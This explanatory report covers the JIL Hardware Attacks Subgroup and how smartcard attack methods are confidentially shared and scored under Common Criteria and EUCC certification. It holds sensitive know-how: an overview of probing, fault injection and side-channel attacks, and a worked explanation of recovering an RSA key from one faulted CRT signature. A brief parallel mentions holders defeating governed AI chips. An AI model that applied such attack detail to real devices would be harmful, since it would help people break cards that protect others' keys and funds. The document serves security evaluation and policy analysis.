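# The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup and the confidential sharing of smartcard attack methods

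## Smartcard chips, physical attacks and security certification

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) is a closed expert group in which chip makers, evaluation laboratories and certification bodies share detailed descriptions of physical attacks on smartcards and similar devices, and keep them from the public. JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, a set of European documents on how to apply the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The group is needed partly because a smartcard has to protect secrets from the person carrying it, and partly because the certification system's rules were too general to specify how a laboratory should test one.

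### What the chip protects, and from whom

A smartcard is a complete computer on a single piece of silicon of at most about 25 square millimetres. Bank cards, phone SIMs and electronic passports all contain one. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), its memory holds cryptographic keys, the customer's account number, a counter of failed PIN attempts and, on some cards, a counter of stored value. An attacker who reads the key may be able to clone the card. Freezing the PIN counter lets an attacker try every PIN, and stopping the value counter from falling creates a prepaid card that never runs out. Holders of some early payphone cards stopped the value counter by putting sticky tape over the contact that supplied the voltage for writing to memory.

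Smartcard security is unusual because the issuer hands the device to someone who may gain from defeating it. Some holders gain little, such as a phone subscriber who breaks their own SIM and can mostly just charge calls to their own account. Anderson recalls hearing from industry executives that no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995. Satellite television changed that. Broadcasters gave each subscriber a card that computed the keys for unscrambling the channels, and often every card held the same secret, so breaking one was enough to make any number of counterfeits. Demand for counterfeits was strong in countries where viewers could not legally buy a subscription. Chips in printer cartridges faced a different opponent, the rival cartridge maker, who was acting lawfully and had a laboratory budget.

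Reid and Looi (2000), in *Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications*, compared a cardholder attacking a smartcard with an intruder in a computer network. The intruder runs a growing risk of detection the longer the attack takes. The cardholder works in private and can collect several copies of the card, destroying some while learning how to attack it, so extra time adds to the cost of the attack but little to the risk of detection. Reid and Looi concluded that whether an attack on a payment card is practical depends on how its cost compares with what it could earn.

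### Three families of physical attack

An invasive attack opens the chip and touches or alters its circuits. In probing, the attacker places fine needles on internal wires to read their signals. A focused ion beam is an instrument similar to an electron microscope that can also cut away material and lay down new conductors, so its operator can rewire a finished chip. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), a tutorial from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, put the price of such equipment at $100,000 to $1 million. The purchase price overstates the barrier, since according to Anderson anyone can rent a focused ion beam for about $100 an hour.

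Fault injection disturbs the chip while it is working. A brief change in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light can make the processor skip a security check or get a calculation wrong. With some cryptographic methods, a single wrong result is enough to work out the key. Lomne put the cost of the equipment at several thousand dollars for voltage disturbances and several tens of thousands for lasers.

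Side-channel analysis takes measurements from a chip while it runs normally, usually of its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. These vary slightly with the data the chip is handling, so statistical analysis of many measurements can recover the key. When the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way of doing this in 1998, every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and the need for countermeasures delayed the industry's development for a couple of years.

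Attackers often use attacks from different families in sequence. Reid and Looi describe a common pattern: the attacker reverse-engineers one card, which is slow and fairly expensive, then uses the results to design a much simpler attack that can often be repeated in seconds on any card of the same type. Most of the time and money goes into finding the method. A good written description would therefore save a thief nearly as much work as it saves a tester, which is the basic reason people would hesitate to publish one.

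### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

The developer first writes a security target, which sets out the product's security properties and the threats they protect against. The security target often follows a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as passports. The developer sends the security target, the design documents and samples of the product to an evaluation laboratory (an ITSEF, in official documents). The laboratory studies the design, looks for weaknesses, attacks the samples and writes up the results in an evaluation technical report. A certification body, which supervises the evaluation, uses the report to check the laboratory's work and issues the certificate if it is satisfied.

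The developer pays the laboratory for the time it spends trying to break the developer's product. In some countries the developer also pays the certification body, though Lomne notes that France treated certification as a free public service. The certification body is there to keep the laboratory's evaluation from being biased toward its customer, and it does this mostly by reading what the laboratory chose to report.

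The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) now gives these roles a legal basis in the EU. It set up the EUCC, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme. Under the regulation's January 2025 text, developers may not assess their own products. A certification body may issue a certificate only after the laboratory's evaluation and the body's own review have both ended without objection. Certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period.

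Evaluators get far more help than a thief would. They usually work from the chip's layout and source code, because reverse-engineering a modern chip from scratch can take months or years. They may also know the sample's secret key, which lets them check quickly whether a measured signal depends on it. This help makes the testing affordable, but someone then has to judge how much harder the same attack would be for an outsider, which is one of the things laboratories can differ on.

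### What AVA_VAN.5 demands

Certificates usually carry an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7, which grades the whole evaluation, including the paperwork and the security of the developer's sites. For physical attacks, the level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, is more informative. It runs from 1 to 5, and a plain EAL4 evaluation includes only AVA_VAN.3. Smartcard makers therefore add AVA_VAN.5 separately and market the result as "EAL4+" or "EAL5+".

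AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential. Attack potential is a points score for the effort an attack needs. According to Lomne, the working rule is that every attack the laboratory tries on a security chip must either fail or score at least 31 points. A laboratory can therefore break a chip and still pass it if the attack scores 31 or more. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test weaknesses that only an attacker above the claimed level could exploit, and that they class these as residual vulnerabilities. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is therefore a claim about the effort needed to break a chip, and its accuracy depends entirely on evaluators having scored the right attacks correctly.

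In *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, Slegers (2017) found that smartcards accounted for 52% of all Common Criteria certificates since 1999 and 98% of those at AVA_VAN.5, although not every listing gives the level. The EUCC rules make certification at this level hard for other products. The European Commission allows certification at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if the EU has already listed agreed evaluation documents for that kind of technology or a suitable protection profile, though a national authority can approve justified exceptions. For smartcards, one of the agreed documents is ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a public guide to scoring attacks that draws on input from JHAS.

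### Certificates in layers

Few firms make a whole smartcard. One company designs the chip, another may write the operating system, and a third may write the passport or payment application that runs on top. Re-evaluating every layer for each finished card would be slow and expensive, so the Common Criteria allow composite evaluation, in which the evaluation of each new layer builds on the certificate of the layer below.

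Lomne's longer example has three rounds of certification. A manufacturer gets its chip certified. A card vendor then puts an operating system on the chip and has the combination certified, reusing the chip's results. Finally, a second vendor adds a passport application and has the complete passport certified, reusing the results for the chip and operating system. Under the current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), the final certificate covers the whole product, not just the newest layer, and the lower layer must have reached at least the same assurance level. Different laboratories and certification bodies, possibly in different countries, can handle each round.

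Certification of the bottom layer, the chip, guarantees less than a buyer might suppose. In Slegers's summary, a certified chip offers protection from the outside, cryptography that does not leak, and the *possibility* of writing secure software, each with qualifications. The software developer still has to use the chip properly. If the first laboratory missed a weakness, that weakness passes into every product built on the chip, because nobody repeats the full set of chip tests when evaluating the higher layers.

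The arrangement works only if laboratories share information. The laboratory that tested the chip prepares a special version of its report, which shows the next laboratory which lines of attack it considered, what it tested and how well the countermeasures held. The EUCC requires the laboratory for the lower layer to share the relevant information with the laboratory for the composite product. Ordinary certification therefore involves some exchange of attack knowledge, but this rule covers only the layers of a single product. It does not require laboratories testing competing chips to share information with each other.

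### Why two laboratories could reach different answers

The Common Criteria apply to firewalls and operating systems as well as chips, so they are written in abstract terms. The introduction to the 2022 edition describes the standard as "intentionally flexible" and cautions that unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". The standard contains no list of attacks to try on a chip. If only one of two laboratories owns a laser bench, both could follow the text faithfully, and one might still fail a chip that the other passes.

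Physical attacks fitted the evaluation criteria especially badly. ITSEC, the European criteria that came before the Common Criteria, stated that it was not intended to cover tamper-resistant enclosures. It was written with networked computers in mind, and Reid and Looi found that this left even basic terms unclear. ITSEC evaluators excluded "study time" when they measured how long an attack took, but it was unclear whether the long reverse-engineering stage counted as study or as part of the attack. A card broken this way had only basic strength if the stage was study, but the same break could support a claim of high strength if it was part of the attack. The Common Criteria settled this point by counting the time needed to work out an attack.

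Reid and Looi also found two contrasting certificates for Mondex, a card that stored electronic cash. In September 1999 the British scheme gave one version the highest ITSEC level, E6, with a strength rating of High. That November the French scheme certified another version under the Common Criteria at EAL1, the lowest level, with resistance only to attackers of low potential. The two versions ran on different chips, the evaluators used different criteria, and the sponsor of the French evaluation may have asked for less. The largest difference was probably scope. The British evaluators left out both the chip and the operating system and assumed that the chip resisted tampering. Yet the chip in the French-certified version had a German certificate with a High rating, while the chip in the British-certified one had no certificate. Given these differences, the pair is better evidence that buyers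 could learn little from a headline rating than that two laboratories disagreed about the same product.

The best evidence of the disagreement comes from Tony Boswell, who was technical manager at SiVenture, a British evaluation laboratory. *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012) lists consistency first among general problems with the standard, whether between national schemes, laboratories or individual evaluations. Boswell added that consistency mattered more as more countries began to issue certificates. National authorities recognise one another's certificates, in Europe under an agreement called SOG-IS, so a bank in one country may be relying on a test done in another. A developer who chooses and pays the laboratory also has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Boswell's slides contain no measurements of how far laboratories diverged. The claim rests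 on professional experience, though Boswell worked inside the system and had little to gain from criticising it.

Boswell proposed that the people who work on one kind of technology agree on what the general standard means for it. For smartcards, the most important work was deciding which attacks a laboratory should try and how it should interpret the results. A shared catalogue of attack methods would settle much of this, and worked technical detail would help different evaluators give the same attack similar scores. Boswell acknowledged that members have to keep reviewing old ratings and that the list of attacks to fit into an evaluation only gets longer. New attacks also seldom come with a clear method, clear conditions under which they apply and known countermeasures, so somebody has to turn a research result into a test that others can repeat.

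The same question of how much attack knowledge to share, and with whom, arises for governed AI chips, which are AI accelerators with built-in functions that report or limit their use. As with smartcards, the holder may want to defeat the chip's functions, and testers would need to know how that could happen.

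## The attacks subgroup: members, meetings and documents

JHAS grew out of the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), a group that the smartcard industry formed. ISCI brought chip makers, card vendors and software developers together with evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Its members wanted laboratories to interpret the Common Criteria in the same way and reach comparable results. Merle, technical manager of the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI, spoke on the group's behalf at the seventh International Common Criteria Conference in 2006. The talk, *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, described ISCI as an informal group of the industry's main players, "now managed by JIL" under the name JHAS.

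ISCI was an initiative of Eurosmart, the Brussels-based association of the digital security industry. An organisation chart in *Achievement and good practices from ISCI* (Guerin, 2013) shows two ISCI working groups, one for evaluation methodology and one, JHAS, for attacks. Both were in SOG-IS's technical domain for smartcards and similar devices, below a Joint Interpretation Working Group of national authorities. The two groups' documents went to the board that develops the Common Criteria, and so reached countries outside Europe that recognise the certificates.

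This position gave JHAS an influence that a trade association lacks. Eurosmart's members could have compiled a list of attacks, but they could not have obliged every laboratory to consider it. The 2013 edition of what is now ENISA's rating guide named the French, German, Dutch, Spanish and British security authorities as the government bodies behind the text, and acknowledged the vendors, laboratories and other companies organised within ISCI and JHAS. Much of the expertise came from companies, but the guide had authority because governments backed it. Boswell thought any such community needed this link between expertise and authority, because otherwise it would produce "solutions in principle" that somebody else still had to adopt.

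The best figures for the group's size date from 2014, when Medwed, of the chip maker NXP, reported that JHAS had roughly 36 members and met every two months.

### An industry-led group with members from outside Europe

Eurosmart's undated web page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes JHAS as an industry-led SOG-IS expert group that Eurosmart operates. Although SOG-IS is a European agreement, the group's experts are "global". They come from the SOG-IS certification bodies, other certification schemes with links to the group, evaluation laboratories, developers and end users. The website of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency also carries the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020). This is a sign that the scoring method has spread beyond Europe, but it does not establish that any Japanese organisation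 is a member of JHAS.

The only person Eurosmart names on the page is the group's director, Laurent di Russo of STMicroelectronics. According to an interview in ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), di Russo runs the chip maker's security certification department for secure connectivity products. The team handles more than 50 certifications, and the company was the first to obtain a certificate under the EUCC. Di Russo therefore knows the work well, but is also employed by a company that sells products whose certificates depend on the attacks and scores the group discusses. Laboratories and certification bodies are there to argue the other side, but no public minutes record how often they do so or whose view prevails.

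It is unclear which organisation JHAS belongs to. Eurosmart's *Information package* (2022) listed it among the working groups that the association operates, with the tasks of giving guidance on the rating method and tracking state-of-the-art attacks. But in Eurosmart's *Addressing Security Standardisation Challenges in the EU*, one of the association's committees counts JHAS among the external organisations it works with. The two descriptions could both be accurate if Eurosmart handles the administration for a group that answers to SOG-IS, but Eurosmart does not explain the arrangement.

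### A public guide and a confidential catalogue

The group's work reaches evaluators through two documents. Anyone can download the rating guide, which explains how to score attacks and describes the main types in general terms. The confidential catalogue, which JHAS members share among themselves, describes the attacks in detail and gives worked example ratings.

The current public version is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its last chapter gives examples of physical attacks, ways around a chip's sensors, fault injection, side-channel analysis, misuse of test features, attacks on random number generators and attacks on software. A group of experts from chip makers, card vendors, operating system suppliers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers compiled the examples. Laboratories must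 consider all of these attacks for every product but need not carry out each one. They choose the appropriate attacks in agreement with the certification body. The list is not exhaustive, and the guide encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

The public descriptions reveal little. The passage on fault injection, for example, lists the effects that a disturbance can have and outlines how a tester proceeds. The tester tries different disturbances until one has a visible effect, then refines its strength, position and timing. The passage gives no settings for any particular design. Someone already working in the field would learn almost nothing from it, and a newcomer would learn what to search for but not how to do it.

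ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies, which can supply fuller descriptions and reference examples for rating. The examples may be more valuable than the descriptions, because two competent evaluators can agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it took an expert or a proficient technician. According to Merle, the group had worked extensively on examples to check the ratings of standard attacks and provide reference points for new ones. An evaluator who has the catalogue can compare the difficulty of an attack with that of one the group has already scored.

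Eurosmart defended the secrecy in its *Response to the Public Consultation* (2026), saying that attack catalogues contain highly sensitive information, such as attack methods, and must remain protected. This argument is strongest for smartcards already in use, which their makers often cannot update. But secrecy also has drawbacks that the response does not discuss. A bank or a passport office can read the public scoring rules, but it cannot compare a laboratory's score with the reference examples unless a certification body shares them. Academic researchers cannot easily point out when cheaper equipment has made an example too generous. As a result, largely the same people set and check the ratings.

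The public documents do not state the catalogue's length, how many attacks it covers, how often the group revises it, or what happens to a member who leaks it.

### Why competitors share at all

Boswell's list of unsolved challenges included several worries about collaboration: killing ideas too early, "stealing" ideas or people, and putting reputations at risk. The slides do not say who bears each risk, but one can guess. A laboratory that has spent months perfecting an attack can win customers with it, but loses that advantage once every other laboratory has the method. The engineer who presents the attack may also get a job offer from someone else at the meeting. A chip maker that describes an attack in great detail may lead the others to wonder whether it found the attack on its own products.

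Guerin, who worked for the card maker Gemalto, gave the fullest account of how people overcame such worries. Guerin was speaking for the methodology group, so some details may not apply to JHAS, but many of the same kinds of organisation took part in both. Guerin said mainly that trust forms between people, not companies, and that people who have never met shouldn't be expected to trust one another much. Guerin also wanted members to contribute ideas and effort to avoid a "spy effect", presumably meaning members who came only to listen. Boswell similarly asked for regular attendance by the same person and for tangible contributions. Medwed's figures are consistent with this account, since 36 members meeting every two months can get to know one another in a year or two.

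Guerin acknowledged that the method has limits. Travel is expensive, and time zones make meetings harder to arrange once a group becomes worldwide. Consensus takes a long time, partly because companies are reluctant to admit that they have a problem, even one that their competitors probably share. Guerin considered the process too slow for urgent needs. This is a nuisance for a methodology group but could be a serious weakness for one that is supposed to follow attacks, unless its members warn each other informally between meetings. There is no public information on whether they do.

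Guerin's other safeguard was to limit how much know-how passes between members. The aim was to share confidence in evaluation results instead of the results themselves, which could reveal a developer's or laboratory's expertise. One of Guerin's examples was the special report that laboratories pass on in composite evaluations.

That solution suits methodology better than attacks. JHAS members are supposed to pool their expertise, and a catalogue entry would be of little use if its contributor left out how the attack worked. The group can, however, leave out whose chip was attacked. In slides on the Common Criteria portal, Schröder of the German company T-Systems, speaking for JHAS, took examples from the collection of attack methods but applied them to theoretical designs to protect the hardware developers' property. A member can then explain what an attack does and how much effort it takes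 without revealing whose chip it broke. This removes some of the embarrassment, but the laboratory still gives away its best technique.

Laboratories probably share their techniques partly because each receives many in return for a few. Another reason is that developers choose their laboratory, and the only one able to perform an attack may lose customers to more lenient competitors. Once the attack is in the common list, every laboratory has to consider it, so the strict one is no longer at a disadvantage. Neither Guerin nor Boswell makes this argument, but it would explain why firms with so much to lose kept taking part.

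People inside the system judged that the sharing worked. The abstract of Boswell's talk, in CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, credited JHAS and its predecessors with bringing attacks from research into common use through "an unprecedented level of collaboration". Boswell had worked on smartcard evaluation rules since 1995 and could compare the group with what came before it. Outsiders cannot know how many attacks the members kept to themselves. Guerin doubted that ISCI's practices would transfer directly to other technologies, which had different markets, working cultures and numbers of participants.

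### From SOG-IS to EU law

The EUCC is now replacing the SOG-IS scheme, which changes the legal standing of the group's public work. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/482, the rating guide became a "state-of-the-art document". Such documents bind laboratories and certification bodies once the Commission lists them in an annex to the regulation. To add or replace one, the Commission must amend the regulation through a formal procedure with the member states. ENISA can issue ordinary guidance without this step.

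The latest revision of the guide shows how long the procedure can take. It is based on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which SOG-IS issued that February. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), in which the national authorities sit, endorsed the EU version on 11 March 2025, but ENISA warned that the text was not yet binding. ENISA now lists version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one and has archived the previous version. The applicable EU text came 22 months after the original, although the recorded changes only clarified who may see a developer's most closely guarded information and added a reference to a new document on composite evaluation.

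A delay of that length does little harm when the changes are so small. Delaying tests for a new type of attack would matter more, but in practice a laboratory can start those earlier, because the guide already tells evaluators to look beyond its examples and the details are not in the public text. The confidential catalogue may therefore help the system respond faster as well as keep the details secret, provided that its keepers can revise it without amending a regulation, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

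In *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, a response to a draft amendment, the industry association Eurosmart called the process for updating the annexes cumbersome and noted that several of the listed documents were not final versions. The Commission has since proposed to revise the Cybersecurity Act, the law on which the EUCC rests, so that technical specifications could take over much of this work. ENISA would publish them on its website except where security concerns justified restricted access. Eurosmart welcomed both the speed of this approach and the exception, and gave attack catalogues as an example of what the exception should protect. If the proposal becomes law in that form, EU legislation will explicitly provide for technical documents that the public may not read. Although Eurosmart itself operates JHAS, it urged ENISA in the same response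 to avoid "overly closed or opaque processes" in ENISA's own working groups.

### What a laboratory must be able to do

Before a laboratory can test smartcards under the EUCC, the national accreditation body must assess its technical competence. For work at the assurance level "high", which includes AVA_VAN.5, the national cybersecurity authority must also authorise it. The country then notifies the European Commission. ENISA's interviewees from the Spanish company Applus+ found authorisation the more complex part because it was new to both the authority and the laboratory.

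According to ENISA, authorisation also includes assessing whether a laboratory or certification body can protect confidential and sensitive data. The guide relies on this assessment when it lets developers share design secrets with authorised evaluators and does not treat those secrets as easier for an attacker to obtain as a result.

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) sets out the technical requirements. A Common Criteria (2006) document already included similar requirements for knowledge and equipment. The laboratory must have unlimited access to the tools it needs and own most of them. They range from chemical equipment for opening packages to microscopes, probe stations, lasers, oscilloscopes and software for analysing a chip's layout. Attackers can rent a focused ion beam by the hour, so they need to own less equipment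 than a laboratory must. The ownership rule still makes sense, because a laboratory that had to hire each instrument would be tempted to skip the tests that needed it.

ENISA requires evaluators to know the standard attacks, to be able to adapt and combine them for the chip they are testing and, in principle, to come up with new ones. Evaluators may use trained operators for the most specialised instruments, but they must understand the physics well enough to direct those operators. This is because a security tester may want to use a focused ion beam in a way that its usual operator, who spends most days looking for manufacturing faults, would not expect.

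The requirements refer laboratories to the rating guide for details of the attacks, but the guide contains only a general outline and refers them to the certification bodies. A new laboratory can therefore learn from public documents which skills it needs, but has to ask a certification body for the fuller attack descriptions that would help it acquire them.

Private companies are also becoming certification bodies. All five authorities behind the 2013 guide were government agencies. The EUCC lets private companies certify products at the lower level, "substantial", and in the Netherlands customers rely on private certification bodies even for "high". The Swedish authority plans to leave EUCC certification to the market, and one company there, atsec, runs both a laboratory and a certification body. A reader who follows ENISA's advice to consult the certification bodies may now be dealing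 with a private firm. It is unclear from the public documents whether every such firm has a copy of the catalogue.

### Where JHAS stands now

The EUCC's makers have set up, or at least encouraged, another body for the kind of work JHAS has done, the EUCC Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (EUCC ISAC). It is a non-profit association that has had a legal structure under Belgian law since early 2024. Its administrator, Pierre-Jean Verrando, told ENISA that it had about 50 members and that its main role was to draft and update technical documents for the scheme, including state-of-the-art documents. A subgroup of the ECCG reviews the drafts. Companies can join if they certify products under the EUCC, or are preparing to, and meet further conditions on motivation and experience.

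The ISAC has close ties to Eurosmart, the old sponsor. Eurosmart (2025) made support for the ISAC one of its priorities, and companies applying to join Eurosmart in 2022 sent their applications to Verrando. But the ISAC's role was still unsettled when ENISA published its interviews in December 2025. Camille Dornier, a legal officer at the Commission, said that the member states' subgroup was still exploring how to work with outside experts and that the ISAC was one option. In May 2026 Eurosmart was still asking the EU to preserve the ISAC and actively use it.

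JHAS has no clearly defined place in this arrangement. Version 2 of the rating guide still credits it as a subgroup "of the SOG-IS", but if it is unclear whether an evaluator's attack software is still beyond the state of the art, the guide refers the question to the "relevant ECCG level". The group could continue as it is, supply the ISAC with drafts or eventually become part of it. The public documents don't indicate which is most likely.

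The rules for joining are just as obscure. Eurosmart publishes its own membership fees, which in 2022 ran up to €25,000 a year for the largest companies, but does not say whether JHAS members must pay them or belong to Eurosmart at all. It does not publish a list of JHAS members, the conditions for admission or who can reject an applicant. Even a laboratory authorised under the EUCC cannot tell from the public record whether JHAS would admit it. Keeping attacks secret does not require keeping the admission rules secret. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, also keeps its attack experts' discussions under a non-disclosure agreement, yet *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the group's other conditions: at most two people per member organisation, suitable expertise and a public encryption key.

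## How the public rating guide scores an attack

The scoring rules are public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* made version 2 of the rating guide binding for certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025, but evaluations already under way could keep using the older version.

Methods simpler than a points table can give very different physical attacks the same rating. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) shows this with examples from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. One method considers only how the attacker reaches the target. It rates an attack over a network as highly feasible, and any attack that needs physical access as "very low", the lowest rating. Another uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies a constant by four weights. The weight for physical access is so small that even the easiest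 physical attack scores about 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated "very low". Under both methods, extracting a key shared by a whole fleet of cars through an open debug port gets the same rating as extracting a key from an evaluated security chip. This may be tolerable for cars, where remote attacks are a large part of the concern. But nearly everyone who attacks a smartcard has it in hand, so a useful method for smartcards has to distinguish between physical attacks.

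### Two phases and six factors

An evaluator scores each attack for identification and for exploitation, then adds the two scores. Identification is the work of devising the attack and demonstrating it on the product, and it ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work a different attacker must do to repeat the attack on another device using the script. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two. ENISA explains that card issuers managing their risks need to know both how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to carry out once the script is on the internet.

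The evaluator scores the whole attack, even if it has several steps. The evaluator does not have to complete the attack to score it. If an experiment reveals part of a key, the evaluator can work out how an attacker would obtain the rest, as long as the complete attack is realistic. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
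|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months (by exception) | 6 | 10 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical+ | 9 | not practical |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
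| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Number of samples | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Open samples | Critical | 9 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Public or not needed | 0 | – |

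The same amount of time earns more points in exploitation than in identification, presumably because an attacker has to spend it again on every card. On the expertise scale, a proficient attacker can carry out a documented procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes, while an expert can turn a newly published paper into a working attack or devise a new one. Anyone who can operate a focused ion beam also counts as an expert, however simple the attack, because the machine is so hard to use. The "multiple expert" rating is for attacks that need experts in entirely different fields, such as cryptography and reverse engineering.

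The number of samples matters because some attacks destroy chips, work only occasionally or need measurements from many devices. If a developer counts the package around the chip as part of the product's security, a package that is hard to remove can add as many as 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation.

Most factors also have a level called "not practical", which gives the attack a High rating by itself. For samples, the threshold for this level depends on n, the number of devices the developer expects to make. It is the smaller of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)²) for identification, and the smaller of 500 and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)³) for exploitation. For a production run of 20,000 cards, the thresholds are 1,025 and 248 samples.

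The time threshold depends on how much the stolen secret is still worth when the attacker gets it. If a card holds only its own keys and the issuer cancels lost cards within days, an attack that takes a week is not practical. A year's work could still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. For evaluators who need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers keep a generation of cards in use.

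The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total points | The product resists attackers with this attack potential |
|---|---|
| 31 and above | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 0–15 | No rating |

A chip that survives a dozen attacks and falls to one scoring 30 does not meet AVA_VAN.5.

### The price lines for equipment

The equipment categories depend mainly on price. Equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised from €10,000 to €200,000, and bespoke above €200,000. ENISA lists a computer, a high-end graphics card and a workstation for voltage disturbances as typical standard tools. Its typical specialised tools include probing stations, high-end lasers, equipment for electromagnetic pulses and low-end focused ion beams. It classes high-end focused ion beams as bespoke.

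These are prices for buying each instrument, new or refurbished, and an attack can cost far less if the attacker rents. At Anderson's figure of about $100 an hour, a 40-hour week on a focused ion beam would cost about $4,000, well inside the standard price range. The guide allows evaluators to reconsider whether a machine is really bespoke if attackers can rent it. But finding a skilled operator may be harder than finding the machine, and ENISA expects the expertise and equipment scores to be consistent.

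If an attack needs two clearly different specialised test benches, the pair counts as bespoke. Benches for side-channel analysis and fault injection are usually too similar to count as bespoke together, so needing both adds only one point. The boundaries between categories also shift as tools become cheaper.

### Three attacks, scored

Medwed, the NXP author who reported the size of JHAS, gave a fault attack on RSA 6 points for identification and 6 for exploitation. An RSA key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, a card can calculate a signature on a message m in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. The best-known fault attack on RSA exploits this shortcut by disturbing the calculation of only one half, say the one modulo p. The faulty signature s′ is still correct modulo q, so s′ᵉ − m, where e is the public exponent,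 is a multiple of q but not of p. Its greatest common divisor with N is therefore q, and the attacker can compute the private key from one faulty signature.

The following ratings would produce Medwed's totals, though other combinations would too. Finding the attack takes less than a day (1 point) and repeating it takes less than an hour (0 points). Both phases need a proficient attacker (2 points each) and specialised equipment (3 points for finding, 4 for repeating). Public knowledge and a few samples add no points. The total of 12 is in the lowest band, so a card vulnerable to this attack could not be rated as resistant even to Basic attackers.

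A probing attack on a chip without countermeasures does somewhat better. Schröder, in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a 2006 talk for JHAS, scored it as follows:

- **Time:** less than a month to identify (3) and less than a week to exploit (4).
- **Expertise:** an expert to identify (5) and, judging by the points, a proficient attacker to exploit (2).
- **Knowledge:** the card's commands, needed only for identification (2 and 0).
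- **Samples:** fewer than ten (0 and 0).
- **Equipment:** specialised (3 and 4).
- **Open samples:** not required (0).

The total is 13 + 10 = 23. Each of these values is the same in the 2025 table, but the result has a different name. In 2006, 23 points meant resistance to "low" attack potential, and today it falls in the Enhanced-Basic band. To justify the score, a laboratory had to read the signal on one internal line and show that a probe could reach the others. According to Schröder, an active shield (a protective layer of wiring that the chip monitors) would raise the score, as would routing that makes the important lines harder to reach.

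A hypothetical attack needs a high-end focused ion beam and more than a month's work in each phase, even with the script. Identification scores 5 points for time, 5 for an expert and 5 for bespoke equipment, which makes 15. Exploitation scores 8, 4 and 6 for the same factors, which makes 18. The total is 33, so the chip passes.

The margin is small, however. If a better script cuts the repeat attack to less than a week, exploitation time drops from 8 points to 4, the total falls to 29 and the chip fails. If the evaluator decides that the ion beam counts as specialised equipment because it can be rented, the score drops by 2 points in each phase and the total also falls to 29. The developer can challenge the scores before certification. If the developer and the evaluator cannot agree, the certification body decides.

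Slegers showed how much depends on the exploitation phase. One table on the slides covers the case of an expert who spends more than six months finding an attack that needs specialised equipment. If another expert can then repeat it in less than a day with the same class of equipment, the lowest total is 24, which leaves the chip seven points short.

### How the guide prices secret knowledge

A developer earns points by keeping information about its design secret. Information that it gives to other firms under a non-disclosure agreement is restricted, and information that stays with particular teams is sensitive. It becomes critical if those teams work in a highly protected environment and need it for their jobs, and "critical+" if only a few individuals can reach it. An attack that depends on critical+ information gets 9 points for that alone, one more than it would get for just under a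 month of work by an expert. Most of this advantage disappears in exploitation, after the first successful attack, because ENISA assumes that the script contains whatever the second attacker needs to know.

#### Open samples

Open samples, which are test devices on which an evaluator can run test software or switch off some protections, raise a similar problem. A related type, the sample with known secrets, has a key or PIN that the evaluator chose or already knows. Both save a great deal of time. For example, an evaluator can quickly scan an open sample for the spot where a laser disturbs the chip, without setting off defences that would disable a normal card. A thief would have to obtain such a device, and the points for open samples reflect how hard that is. These points apply only to identification, since the guide forbids using open samples in exploitation.

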